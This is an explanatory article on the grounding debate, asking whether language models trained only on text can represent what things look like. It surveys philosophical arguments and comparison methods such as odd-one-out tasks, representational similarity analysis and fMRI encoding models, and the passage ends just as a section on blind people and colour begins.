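# Can language models trained only on text know what things look like? The grounding debate and the evidence from human judgements and brain recordings

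## What grounding means, and how a language model is compared with people and brains

Grounding is the connection between a representation, such as a word or a pattern of activity in a brain or a computer, and whatever it represents. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem in its best-known form, asking how the symbols inside a computer program could mean anything in themselves when the program has access only to other symbols. The question returned with large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

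Suppose a language model's training data includes recipes, novels and gardening advice that mention lemons, but no pictures. The model will write that lemons are yellow, because people have written so many times. It is harder to find out whether anything in the model corresponds to how yellow looks, or to yellow's place between green and orange.

Although leading models now learn from images as well as text, text-only models are better suited to testing what can be learned from text alone. A vision-language model is trained on images together with text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually build one by adding a component that encodes pictures to a language model and training it further. When such a model gets the colour of a lemon right, it is hard to tell which part of the training supplied the answer. A text-only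 language model is trained without images, sound or video, so if its concepts still line up with those of people who can see, the information must have come from the text. Sighted people wrote most of that text, however, so the experiment measures how much of the visible world gets into words, not what a mind could work out if neither it nor the writers it learned from could see.

### Words as lists of numbers

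A language model's basic training task is to predict the next token in a text. A token may be a whole word, a piece of one such as "-ing", or a punctuation mark. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, and from the lists for the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of words.

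The list of numbers is called an embedding, or vector, and can be treated as a position in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up in nearby positions. "Lemon" and "lime" both appear with "squeeze", "zest" and "slice", so their embeddings lie close together, though nobody labelled the two as related. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) connect this with an idea linguists held in the 1950s, that a word's contexts reveal its meaning.

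Researchers often measure how close two embeddings are by the cosine of the angle between them: cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of the vector a. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. One minus the cosine gives a measure of dissimilarity.

A model produces a new embedding for each token at each of its layers, the successive stages of its computation, so researchers have to choose which layer to use. A whole sentence can also have an embedding. If the sentence describes a photograph, its embedding is called a caption embedding, and researchers can use it to compare a model that takes no images with a person who has looked at the photograph.

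### Three things that "knowing what a lemon looks like" can mean

People may disagree about whether a text-only model knows what lemons look like only because they mean different things by "knowing". One meaning is that the model can state facts about appearance, such as that lemons are yellow, that their skin is dimpled, and that limes are greener. A quiz can test this, but a system can pass it by repeating sentences from its training text.

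Knowing what things look like may also mean that the model's concepts are arranged like a perceiver's, with a lemon's colour closer to a banana's than to a plum's, and orange between red and yellow. This requires more of the model, since hardly any text spells out the thousands of comparisons involved.

The question may instead be whether anything in the model is connected to actual lemons. A city map without place names can have every distance right without identifying the city. Similarly, a model could represent how things relate to one another without being connected to the things themselves.

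Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of the word "grounding". Referential grounding is whatever makes a representation refer to particular things or properties in the world: the word "Paris" refers to the city, and so, arguably, does a map of Paris. Sensorimotor grounding ties a representation to perception or bodily action. Their example is the concept of football, which in a person may be linked to the movement of kicking, the sight of a pitch and the sound of the ball. The other three uses matter less here. Relational grounding links a word to other words, as "bachelor" is linked to "unmarried". Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other. Epistemic grounding links words to a store of facts, such as a medical database.

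A model trained only on text lacks sensorimotor grounding in vision by construction, but whether it could have referential grounding is disputed. Harnad thought that sensory representations would supply the missing link between words and the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that tying a word to an inner image only joins one representation to another, and the image then needs its own connection to the world. On their view, training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (June 2026) focuses on how referential and relational grounding affect each other. It proposes that people's practice of referring to things leaves traces in the relations among words, and that training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside a model. If so, a model could gain a connection to the world through the relations among words.

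Experiments can measure the arrangement much more easily than the connection. The methods below all measure the arrangement, or at least what information the embeddings contain.

### The odd-one-out task

The simplest way to learn how people arrange concepts is to ask them how similar two things are, such as two colours or two sounds. Psychologists have long collected these answers for every pair in a table and used the table to work out a spatial layout. Ku and colleagues point out that one can put the same question to a language model as a prompt. With numerical ratings, though, one rater's 7 may be another's 5. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, give this mismatch as the reason researchers turned to questions about three items at a time.

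In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three items and picks the one that fits least. Given lemon, banana and plum, most people would presumably pick the plum. That choice implies that lemon and banana are the most similar pair, so the task gives information about similarity without a rating scale. For a model, researchers compute the three pairwise similarities from its embeddings, find the most similar pair, and take the remaining item as the model's choice. A random choice would match a given person's choice 33.3% of the time, which is the chance level. A thousand objects make about 166 million possible triplets, so experiments can only sample them.

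In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, the task is instead to choose which of two terms, A or B, is closer in meaning to a third, C. A score of 50% is therefore no better than chance, although it would be well above chance in the odd-one-out task. Each triplet had at least 17 human judgements, and the average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time, so a model that scores 82% does as well as a typical participant.

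Some disagreements between models and people are weak evidence that the models lack visual knowledge, or even that they made a mistake. For the anchor "cat" and the options "rat" and "meow", most people chose "meow", while every model trained only on next-word prediction chose "rat". The instruction was to judge closeness in meaning, and either answer fits it, since a rat is an animal like a cat and a meow is the sound a cat makes.

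Researchers can take a model's choice from its embeddings or from its answer to a prompt, and the results can differ a great deal. One model with 450 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 82% on its embeddings. The version its developers had further trained to follow instructions almost never gave a valid answer when Linhardt and colleagues prompted it. The 82% is slightly inflated because it comes from the best of the model's layers, but the gap is large enough to show that a poor answer need not mean poor embeddings. Ku and colleagues caution that finding a pattern in a model's internal states does not establish that the pattern affects its behaviour. To test that, researchers have to alter the internal states and see what happens to the output.

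### Comparing tables of dissimilarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how a model and a brain arrange the same set of items. A model has thousands of units and a brain scan has thousands of measuring points, and nobody knows which units correspond to which points. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), the paper that introduced the method, identifies this matching problem as the obstacle to testing models against brain data. RSA avoids the problem by comparing the distances between items instead of the raw numbers. The tutorial *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens this to comparing the layouts of São Paulo and Madison, Wisconsin, which is possible even though São Paulo is vastly larger.

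The procedure takes a set of items and, for each system, works out the dissimilarity of every pair. Four fruits make six pairs. The researcher then ranks the pairs from most alike to least alike in each system and correlates the two sets of ranks. With invented numbers for human judgements and for a model's embeddings, it looks like this:

| Pair | Human rank | Model rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
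| lemon–banana | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| cherry–plum | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| lemon–cherry | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| banana–cherry | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| lemon–plum | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| banana–plum | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Here the squared differences add up to 4 and n is 6, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. A score of 1 means that both systems order the pairs identically, and a score near 0 means that the two orders have little or no relation.

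The odd-one-out task would give perfect agreement on the same fruits. The human and model rankings differ, but they have the same closest pair in each of the four possible triplets. A percentage from one method is therefore not interchangeable with a correlation from the other.

Ranks are safer because a distance twice as large in a model need not produce a difference twice as large in a brain signal. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend assuming only that the dissimilarities fall in the same order in both. They also tested rank measures on simulated data, where they knew the true arrangement. Spearman's coefficient gave higher scores to two crude models, which sorted the items into categories and predicted many exact ties, than to the true model. Kendall's τ_A, another rank measure, put the true model first.

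Rotating every vector in the model by the same amount leaves the RSA score unchanged, since rotation alters neither the lengths of vectors nor the angles between them. This holds for cosine and straight-line distances, but not for correlation distance, also common, which subtracts each vector's own average first. So the order of the numbers in a model's vectors does not matter, nor does whether any single number means anything by itself. This also limits what RSA can show about grounding. The table of distances has nothing in it that connects the vectors to actual lemons, and the researcher matches the model's row for "lemon" with the person's row for lemons.

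A high score also doesn't show why two systems agree. A model could place cherries and plums together because both are stone fruits, or because cooks put both in tarts, without colour playing any part. Four items would also be far too few in practice. One common test shuffles the labels to estimate how often a score this high would occur by chance, and four labels can be arranged in only 24 ways. Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 20 items for that test.

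Real data are noisy and people differ, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given the data. Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for it. For the upper bound, they average all participants' tables and correlate the average with each participant's own table. This is slightly too high because each person's data went into the average. For the lower bound, they leave that person out of the average. A model that scores between the two bounds fits about as well as the data allow. If the ceiling is low, researchers need better measurements before they can attribute a low score to the model.

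### Brain scans and encoding models

The brain recordings in this debate come largely from functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. A person lies in a scanner and looks at pictures while the machine tracks blood oxygen in small volumes of tissue called voxels. A voxel is typically a few millimetres across and can represent a million or so brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* On the standard account, active neurons use more oxygen, nearby vessels deliver more fresh blood than the neurons need, and the surplus raises the signal. In healthy people, the signal peaks about 4 to 5 seconds after the stimulus, according to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. fMRI therefore can't show what single cells do. It also loses most of the timing, because one scan takes a second or two and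 a neuron can fire more than a hundred times in that period.

There is also doubt about the standard account of the fMRI signal. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen use alongside the ordinary fMRI signal in 40 people who did mental arithmetic or recalled events from their own lives. In about 40% of the voxels whose signal changed significantly, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. In the main comparison, arithmetic against a control task, this was true of 31% of the voxels where the signal rose and 66% of those where it fell. These figures may not carry over to vision, because none of the tasks consisted simply of looking at pictures, and older work on the sensory parts of the cortex found that blood flow and oxygen use rose together. The findings also affect the interpretation of predictions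 more than their accuracy. A regression can use any consistent relation between pictures and signal, in either direction, but it is predicting blood oxygen rather than oxygen use.

An encoding model makes such predictions from embeddings. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes the procedure. Researchers record brain responses to many stimuli and describe each stimulus by a list of features, here the numbers in its embedding z. For each voxel separately, they then fit weights w so that the weighted sum w · z is close to the voxel's measured response r. The usual method, ridge regression, picks the weights that minimise Σ(r − w · z)² + λ|w|², where the sum runs over the stimuli. The second term penalises large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength λ by testing several values on data held out from the fitting.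 Without the penalty, a regression with thousands of features could fit the noise in its own data almost perfectly and fail to predict responses to new stimuli. A typical dataset from a 3-tesla scanner has about 100,000 voxels, which means 100,000 regressions.

The score comes only from held-out stimuli, which were not used in the fitting. For each voxel, researchers either correlate the predicted responses with the measured ones or compute R², the share of the variance in the measured responses that the predictions account for. For example, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) represents each image by 300 numbers, fits the weights on 80% of the images and tests them on the other 20%.

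Researchers estimate a voxel's noise ceiling by showing a person the same picture more than once. The voxel responds somewhat differently each time, but the encoding model predicts the same response, so it can explain only the part that repeats. If S is the variance due to the pictures and N the variance due to noise, the ceiling on R² is S / (S + N/k), where k is the number of showings averaged. If a voxel's noise variance is three times its signal variance, the ceiling is 1/4 with one showing and 1/2 with three. A ceiling of 1/4 on R² corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. A model that correlates at 0.4 with single responses in this voxel has therefore reached 80% of the best possible correlation, or 64% of the explainable variance, so it matters which figure a paper reports.

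Encoding models are a looser test than basic RSA. Fitting an encoding model can give weight to the directions in the embeddings that help predict a given voxel and set the rest close to zero, whereas basic RSA uses every dimension without reweighting. A language model might therefore predict a brain region well even though the two arrange concepts differently overall.

Another problem is that features of the world are correlated. In the data that Dupré la Tour and colleagues use for teaching, participants watched short silent film clips, and the researchers first predicted brain activity from labels for what each clip showed. The labels predicted activity in high-level visual cortex, the later stages of the visual system, where some areas respond most to faces, bodies, places or other categories. They also seemed to predict it in early visual areas and in areas sensitive to motion, because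 what a clip shows correlates with how things in it look and move. When the researchers fitted the labels jointly with a measure of motion, the labels predicted activity only in the category areas, and the motion measure accounted for activity in the early and motion-sensitive ones. A language model's embedding of a caption may likewise predict activity in a region only because it correlates with something else the region responds to, and a score above zero does not rule this out. Nili and colleagues call it "a very low bar" for a model to explain some of the variance in a brain region, since many quite different models will do so, and they call for direct comparisons between rival models.

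## The argument that text alone cannot supply meaning, and the replies

Critics of artificial intelligence argued that no arrangement of symbols amounts to meaning long before anyone could compare a language model's embeddings with a brain scan. If they are right, a model could reproduce human similarity judgements perfectly and the word "lemon" would still mean nothing to it. The case rests on three thought experiments, from 1980, 1990 and 2020, which differ on what a system without access to the world would lack.

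### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes in return, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker. The argument is:

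1. A computer program works on symbols by their shapes alone.
2. The person in the room does the same, gives excellent answers, and understands no Chinese.
3. Therefore working on symbols by their shapes, however well, is not enough for understanding.

Some critics replied that the person is only one part of the system and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that someone could memorise the rulebook, and so contain the whole system, and still understand no Chinese. Others suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera. Searle replied that the camera would only deliver more symbols to the room. So the Chinese Room argument gives no reason to think a vision-language model is better able to understand than a text-only one. Coelho Mollo and Millière set the argument aside, partly because Searle did not explain what understanding is.

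Harnad's 1990 question about how symbols get their meaning, known as the symbol grounding problem, was narrower than Searle's, because it did not depend on whether the system understands anything. Imagine trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese:

1. The dictionary defines every symbol by means of other symbols.
2. A learner who knows none of them can only go from one symbol to the next.
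3. A system that has nothing but symbols is in the same position as this learner.
4. Therefore its symbols have meaning only for people who can already read them.

The sensory link that Harnad proposed would require a system to have records of how objects appear to it and a way to pick out the features that all members of a category share. He expected neural networks to do this, and directed his argument against programs that manipulate explicit symbols by explicit rules. Language models are neural networks, but they receive only text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think these models face the same problem, with vectors in place of symbols.

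Harnad agrees that language models don't escape the grounding problem. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on the blog *Skywritings*, he argues that vector algebra is just another way of manipulating arbitrary symbols. A word is directly grounded for people who can recognise and handle the thing it names, and from only about 1,000 such words they could learn the rest of a dictionary through definitions alone. For example, someone who has seen lemons and pears can learn what a quince is from a description. A text-only model has no directly grounded words, so on this view it can't learn what words mean from definitions, however many it reads.

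### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, though it has never seen anything on land. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. Because the octopus is superintelligent, a lack of intelligence cannot explain its failures.

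Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning, for them, is a relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. Their argument is then short:

1. Meaning relates linguistic form to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from only one of the two things it relates.
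4. Therefore a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

They also predicted that the octopus would be unable to give a sensible answer if an islander asked for help building a coconut catapult. That prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often answered such questions plausibly, and the models have improved a great deal since.

Good answers do not refute the argument about meaning, though, because a sceptic can accept that the octopus writes excellent instructions and still deny that it means anything by them. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, point out that language models now pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. They take this as proof that predicting language well requires no grounding, but they still think that intelligence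 requires it. On their view, a system gets grounding by acting in an environment with consistent rules and seeing the results. The environment could be digital, so the system needs no body.

As *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) describes the case, the octopus would also be unable to find a coconut among other objects. Improvements in language models' conversation do not remove that difficulty.

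### What a perfect learner could recover from text

The weakest step in the octopus argument is the claim that form contains no evidence about what it relates to. Bender and Koller themselves discussed a possible exception. Programmers write tests in which they assert that two expressions have the same value. Since these assertions are mostly true, someone who read enough tests could work out a good deal about what the code computes without running it. Ordinary sentences can give the same kind of evidence. For example, "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" shows that two descriptions fit one animal.

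Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how much meaning a perfect learner could acquire from something better than any collection of text, an oracle that truthfully answers whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner uses the oracle to turn each expression into a representation. A separate procedure, without the oracle, then takes two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The learner succeeds only if every such decision is correct.

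In some languages, a learner can always work out which expressions are equal by putting questions to an oracle. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Simple arithmetic is an example, since 2+2 is 4 in any sum. For each target expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals the target, and records the position of the first that does. "4" and "2+2" therefore get the same number. The learner ends up with a complete record of which expressions are equal, but the record doesn't show that they are about quantities, so even this positive result concerns only relations between expressions.

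The negative result comes from languages in which an expression's value depends on its context. Suppose a language contains a name, M, for a number that the text never reveals and that may be infinite. One program prints whether some number n is less than M, and another prints "True". The learner asks the oracle whether the two programs agree when n is ten, a thousand and a million, and the answer is yes each time. These answers fit both an infinite M and an M of 1,000,001. The learner has to stop asking at some point, and will then have the same representations for both languages, although the languages differ for larger n. So no learner can be right about every language in this family.

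The proof depends on requiring the learner to be right in infinitely many cases. If n could not exceed a million, the learner could find M, or learn that it lies above the limit, with about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. With no limit on n, a camera would not help either, unless M happened to be visible. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder. They leave open what happens if the learner may make some mistakes, and their model excludes words such as "that", whose reference can depend on the situation outside the text.

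In August 2026 a second proof replaced certainty with probability. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, also changed the target from what an expression stands for to what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. A builder who shouts "Slab!" usually means that someone should bring one. Let M now be the speaker's intended meaning, U the words, and C the context, which includes the surroundings, the people present and the earlier conversation. The uncertainty about M that remains after reading the words, measured in bits, has two parts:

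H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is what stays unclear even to a listener who shares the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is small, since people mostly understand one another. I(M; C | U) is what the context would have cleared up, and a reader who has only the words cannot recover it. If there are N possible meanings, the probability p of choosing the right one satisfies

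p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − h(p)) / log₂(N − 1)

where h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event that has probability p. Take twelve possible pronouns and words that leave all of them equally likely. H(M | U) is then log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, and the formula allows a success rate of exactly one in twelve, the same as blind guessing. A second theorem gives a similar limit for meanings that vary continuously, such as colours.

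The formula applies to any way of representing the words, including the internal states of a model trained on unlimited text. Cheng and Cotterell tested it on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" The formula gives a best possible accuracy of about 94% for identifying the intended pronoun. A simple rule, which copies the pronoun if the line contains one and otherwise guesses "I", reached 85%, and the language models did little better. They then tested the formula on 38,975 rounds of a game in which one player describes a coloured chip so that another can pick it out from three. According to the formula, the colour could be recovered from the description alone, to within a set tolerance, at most 70% of the time, and all the models scored below that.

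Three of the six models tested were vision-language models, and the limit applied to them too, because they received only the words. It would apply equally to a sighted person who read "darkish red" without seeing the chips, so the result does not reveal a gap between systems that can see and systems that can't. The result also concerns only single utterances. "Darkish red" doesn't identify a chip, but thousands of such messages could still show that darkish red is closer to maroon than to lime. A language model that reads a whole conversation also has part of the context that the formula leaves out. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of added context to later work.

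The theorem does support Bender and Koller on the point they cared about most, since they defined meaning through the speaker's intention. But it makes the answer a matter of degree rather than yes or no, because how much of the intention a reader can recover depends on how much speakers leave to the context.

### Meaning as relations among internal states

Piantadosi, a psychologist, and Hill, then at the AI company DeepMind, reject the definition of meaning behind the octopus argument, objecting that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice", "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion", though these words pick out no object. "The morning star" and "the evening star" pick out the same planet, yet people once took them for two. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online,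 and it would still be a stamp because someone pays for it so that a letter will be delivered.

Conceptual role theory holds that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its role among other concepts. For example, people find the formula f = ma meaningful even if they have no idea what force and mass ultimately are. If the theory is right, we would find out what a language model means by examining how its internal states relate to one another. Knowing that its training data was text would not settle the question.

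Piantadosi and Hill also explain how text could supply these roles. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner can reason backwards from the writing to the concepts, much as physicists worked out a theory of gravity from the motion of the Moon. They cite mathematical results showing that a one-dimensional record of a system over time can sometimes reveal the geometry of the whole system. They argue that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could extract from text.

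The main objection is that a network of relations can be consistent and have nothing to do with our world. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that there are indefinitely many such networks, ask what makes one of them the right one, and argue that only some link to the world could rule out coincidence. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories which explain meaning by the inferences people draw need some interaction with the world, as when someone points and says "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill can reply that the network in a language model didn't arise by chance, because people who live in the world produced the text. This is a good reply, but it relies on where the text came from, so relations among internal states are no longer enough to explain meaning.

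The theory also suits some words much better than others. For "and" and "or", relations may be all there is to the meaning, as Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. "Postage stamp" depends heavily on what people do with stamps, which text describes well. "Yellow" is among the hardest cases. Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus's concepts lack physical appearance, which they regard as one missing part of a concept's role. They compare the octopus to people who do not know that water is H₂O, whose concept of water is incomplete but not empty. This concession is modest for most purposes, but physical appearance is what is in dispute when the question is whether a text-only model knows what lemons look like.

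### Reference through causes and history

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that reference matters and argue that language models can have it. They take two conditions from philosophical theories of how brain states come to be about things. An internal state has to carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. Smoke carries information about fire but meets only the first condition. Neurons in the early visual cortex that respond to edges meet both, since evolution selected them for detecting edges. The second condition also explains error, because a neuron that fires when there is no edge is not doing what it was selected to do.

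Some critics of this argument say that a language model can carry information about the world in the way testimony does. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it, because what they have heard and read goes back to people who have. A language model's training text also goes back to such people.

They add a thought experiment of their own, about an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A neural network trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could ask for. Yet, like a language model, it would have learned only from records of people's lives, never from direct contact with the world. They grant that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but treat this as a difference of degree.

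The second condition is harder to meet. Training on text prediction rewards a model for choosing the right next token, and which token comes next is a fact about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In one common method, people rank the model's answers partly by truthfulness, and training then favours answers like those they ranked highly. They argue that because an answer's truth depends on the world, this training selects internal states for getting the world right. In their 2026 summary of the argument, they add more tentatively that text prediction may be enough in some formal domains. For example, models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game develop internal states that track the position on the board.

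Harnad replies that they have changed the subject. In his view, a word is grounded directly by the ability to recognise and handle the thing it names, and a language model can do neither. He accepts that testimony works for people, including those born blind, but only because they can connect what they hear with words they have grounded through their own senses.

Wolfgang Stegemann raises a different objection in a comment on the 2026 summary, comparing a language model to a thermometer, which tracks temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept the comparison, since they claim only that a model's states are about things, and say explicitly that this requires no mind or understanding. But the comparison shows how modest their conclusion is. A thermometer arguably meets their conditions too, because its makers chose its liquid for the information it carries.

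Human rankings also may not track the truth, because people reward answers they believe to be true. If most raters share a mistake, training will favour it, so training may select for the raters' opinion of the world rather than its actual state. The two coincide for the colour of lemons, but the theory needs an account of which one the model's states represent.

Other philosophers attribute reference to the history of words instead of to training. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Mandelkern and Linzen hold that a model's input consists of words that already have a history of referring to things, and Koch argues that a model can inherit the reference of names as people do. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* objects that a historical chain leading back to Paris does not explain how the model uses what it inherits, for instance to distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Cojocariu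 (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

### Looking inside, and the proposal about co-occurrence

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that objections based on missing symbols or grounding are premature until researchers have characterised the models' representations, as summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Her argument turns a philosophical dispute into a research programme, which includes most of the experiments in this field.

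Its limit is that some of the proposed conditions lie outside the model. If reference depends on where the training text came from, or on why training kept a certain internal state, two models with identical numbers inside could differ in what they refer to, and we could not find the difference by examining those numbers. Information that we can find in the numbers may also play no part in the model's behaviour, which Cheng and Cotterell list as a limitation of their own tests.

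Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, propose an account of meaning that depends on both the inside and the outside of the model. They start from findings that models trained separately on text, images and sound arrange concepts in similar ways, and that brain recordings show similar arrangements. They argue that this happens because things that occur together in people's experience also occur together in what people produce. Someone who describes a hiking trip uses "mountain", "trail" and "camping", and a photograph of the trip may show a mountain and a trail. The patterns in text and images therefore have the same cause, and Ramidi and Scharp propose that meaning requires only the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way.

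They interpret the Platonic representation hypothesis as the claim that the shared arrangement reveals the fundamental structure of reality, and they don't make that claim themselves. "Dragon" has similar neighbours in English and Portuguese even though dragons don't exist. Their account covers such words because it requires only that a word belong to a system that arose from people's experience, not that the word refer to anything.

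Much of the proposal depends on the phrase "in the right way", which they admit they only sketch. If it means that people's contact with the world produced the patterns, then almost any text qualifies, and the proposal amounts to the causal half of Coelho Mollo and Millière's account without its selection requirement. Its defenders must then either explain why a simple table of word counts compiled from the same text doesn't also have meaning, or accept that it does.

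They also suggest that the octopus could learn what "coconut" refers to if it had a camera. It would arrange its images by similarity, search for the mapping that best aligns them with the arrangement of words, and then work out which images the words go with, even if it had never seen a coconut. This counters the claim that expertise in words would be useless for finding coconuts, because the mapping depends on how the words are arranged. But the camera gives the octopus a new sense. The example supports the view that text can prepare a system to connect words with things, but it doesn't show that the original octopus could make that connection from text alone.

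Ramidi and Scharp themselves raise a further problem. Methods for making embeddings share many mathematical steps, which may force different kinds of data into a similar shape, as a ZIP archive makes a text and a photograph look alike from outside. Some of the similarity could then come from the methods.

### Relations and content

Much of this disagreement is easier to follow if we separate how concepts are arranged from what they contain. Xie and Alanwar compare language to a codebook. Each word is an index into a table, and the people who use the table hold the content of its entries, which they acquired through their senses. Text contains the indices and the relations among them, so a model can learn which entries are similar and how they combine, but it has to infer the content of each entry from its neighbours.

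Knowing how similar colours are to one another can narrow down which name belongs to which colour without settling it. In a simplified case, twelve hues are evenly spaced around a circle, each most similar to the two beside it. A learner who knows all the similarities between the named hues, but has never seen a colour, receives twelve unlabelled paint samples and can judge how similar they are. There are 24 ways to match names to samples that fit every similarity, because the circle can be turned to twelve positions and also flipped over. If someone points out the yellow sample, two ways remain. Pointing out a second sample settles the rest, unless it is directly opposite yellow. Real colours are less evenly arranged, which reduces the number of possible matches further.

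A learner with the right relations between words needs very little contact with the world to connect all its words to things. Piantadosi and Hill draw on a finding that a text-only model, given a few examples linking colour words to colour codes, could place other colour words correctly. This also fits Harnad's view that grounding some words directly is enough to ground the rest. But the relations alone do not supply those first few links.

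Relations alone don't settle what the arrangement is about either. The months of the year also form a circle of twelve in which each is closest to its two neighbours, so the same arrangement could represent either months or hues. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on a long-standing point in philosophy that mappings between two sets of things are trivial to find. In practice, a language model's "yellow" is tied to lemons, traffic lights and egg yolks as well as to orange and green. No month has these connections, so an accidental match is much less likely. But a match is still not enough for reference, because under the theories that allow reference, it also matters how the match came about.

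Suppose, finally, that the learner uses an instrument that measures light to match every colour name to the right paint sample. It can now sort paint as well as anyone. Whether it knows what yellow looks like depends on whether that knowledge requires more than sorting and comparing, and a similarity score measures only the comparing. A sighted person looking at the same samples also experiences their appearance, which nobody has found a way to put into words.

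### What each position predicts

These views lead to different expectations about what happens when researchers compare a text-only model's concepts with those of people. Some lead to none.

| Position | Expected result of the comparison | What would count against the position |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | None in particular | No result of this kind |
| Harnad | A match is possible, since people with grounded words wrote the text | A system without senses that can recognise the things its words name |
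| Bender and Koller | Failures on questions that depend on things outside the text | Success on such questions, though not against their definition of meaning |
| Piantadosi and Hill | A match, closer in better models | A lasting mismatch in models that use the words well |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | A match is neither required nor sufficient | Evidence that training did not select the relevant states for the information they carry |
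| Ramidi and Scharp | A match across text, images and brain recordings | A match that disappears when researchers control for the embedding method |

Such experiments most severely test the views of Piantadosi and Hill and of Ramidi and Scharp, who all expect the relations in text to resemble the relations in people's minds. If text-only models arranged visible things very differently from people, that would be strong evidence against both views, at least for words like "yellow". Pavlick predicts no particular result but holds that such results should decide the matter.

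Searle and Harnad could both accept a high score. They can say that the arrangement was in the heads of the people who wrote the text, and that the model copied it. They can say the same if the comparison is with activity in the visual cortex, since the writers could see.

A model might arrange fruit in the same way before and after fine-tuning, and so get the same alignment score. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the fine-tuned model still has the stronger claim to refer to fruit, because training has rewarded it for accurate answers. To test this, researchers would have to find the states that carry the information, change them, and see whether the model's statements about fruit change as well.

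Comparing text-only models with people born blind is one way to test whether words alone can teach what things look like. Like the models, people born blind learn about colour largely from what sighted people say, but they also have touch, hearing and other experience of the world. If words alone are enough to learn how colours relate, the models should do about as well as blind people on questions about which colours are similar. If Harnad is right that people understand testimony only by connecting it with their own experience, blind people could have an advantage, particularly on questions where other senses help, such as the shape or texture of a lemon.

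## Colour and appearance learned from words: people born blind and text-only models

In the seventeenth century the philosopher John Locke argued that a person born blind could learn to call marigolds yellow and still think that yellow was a texture. Psychologists tested this claim for decades before anyone asked a language model similar questions.

### Which colours are alike

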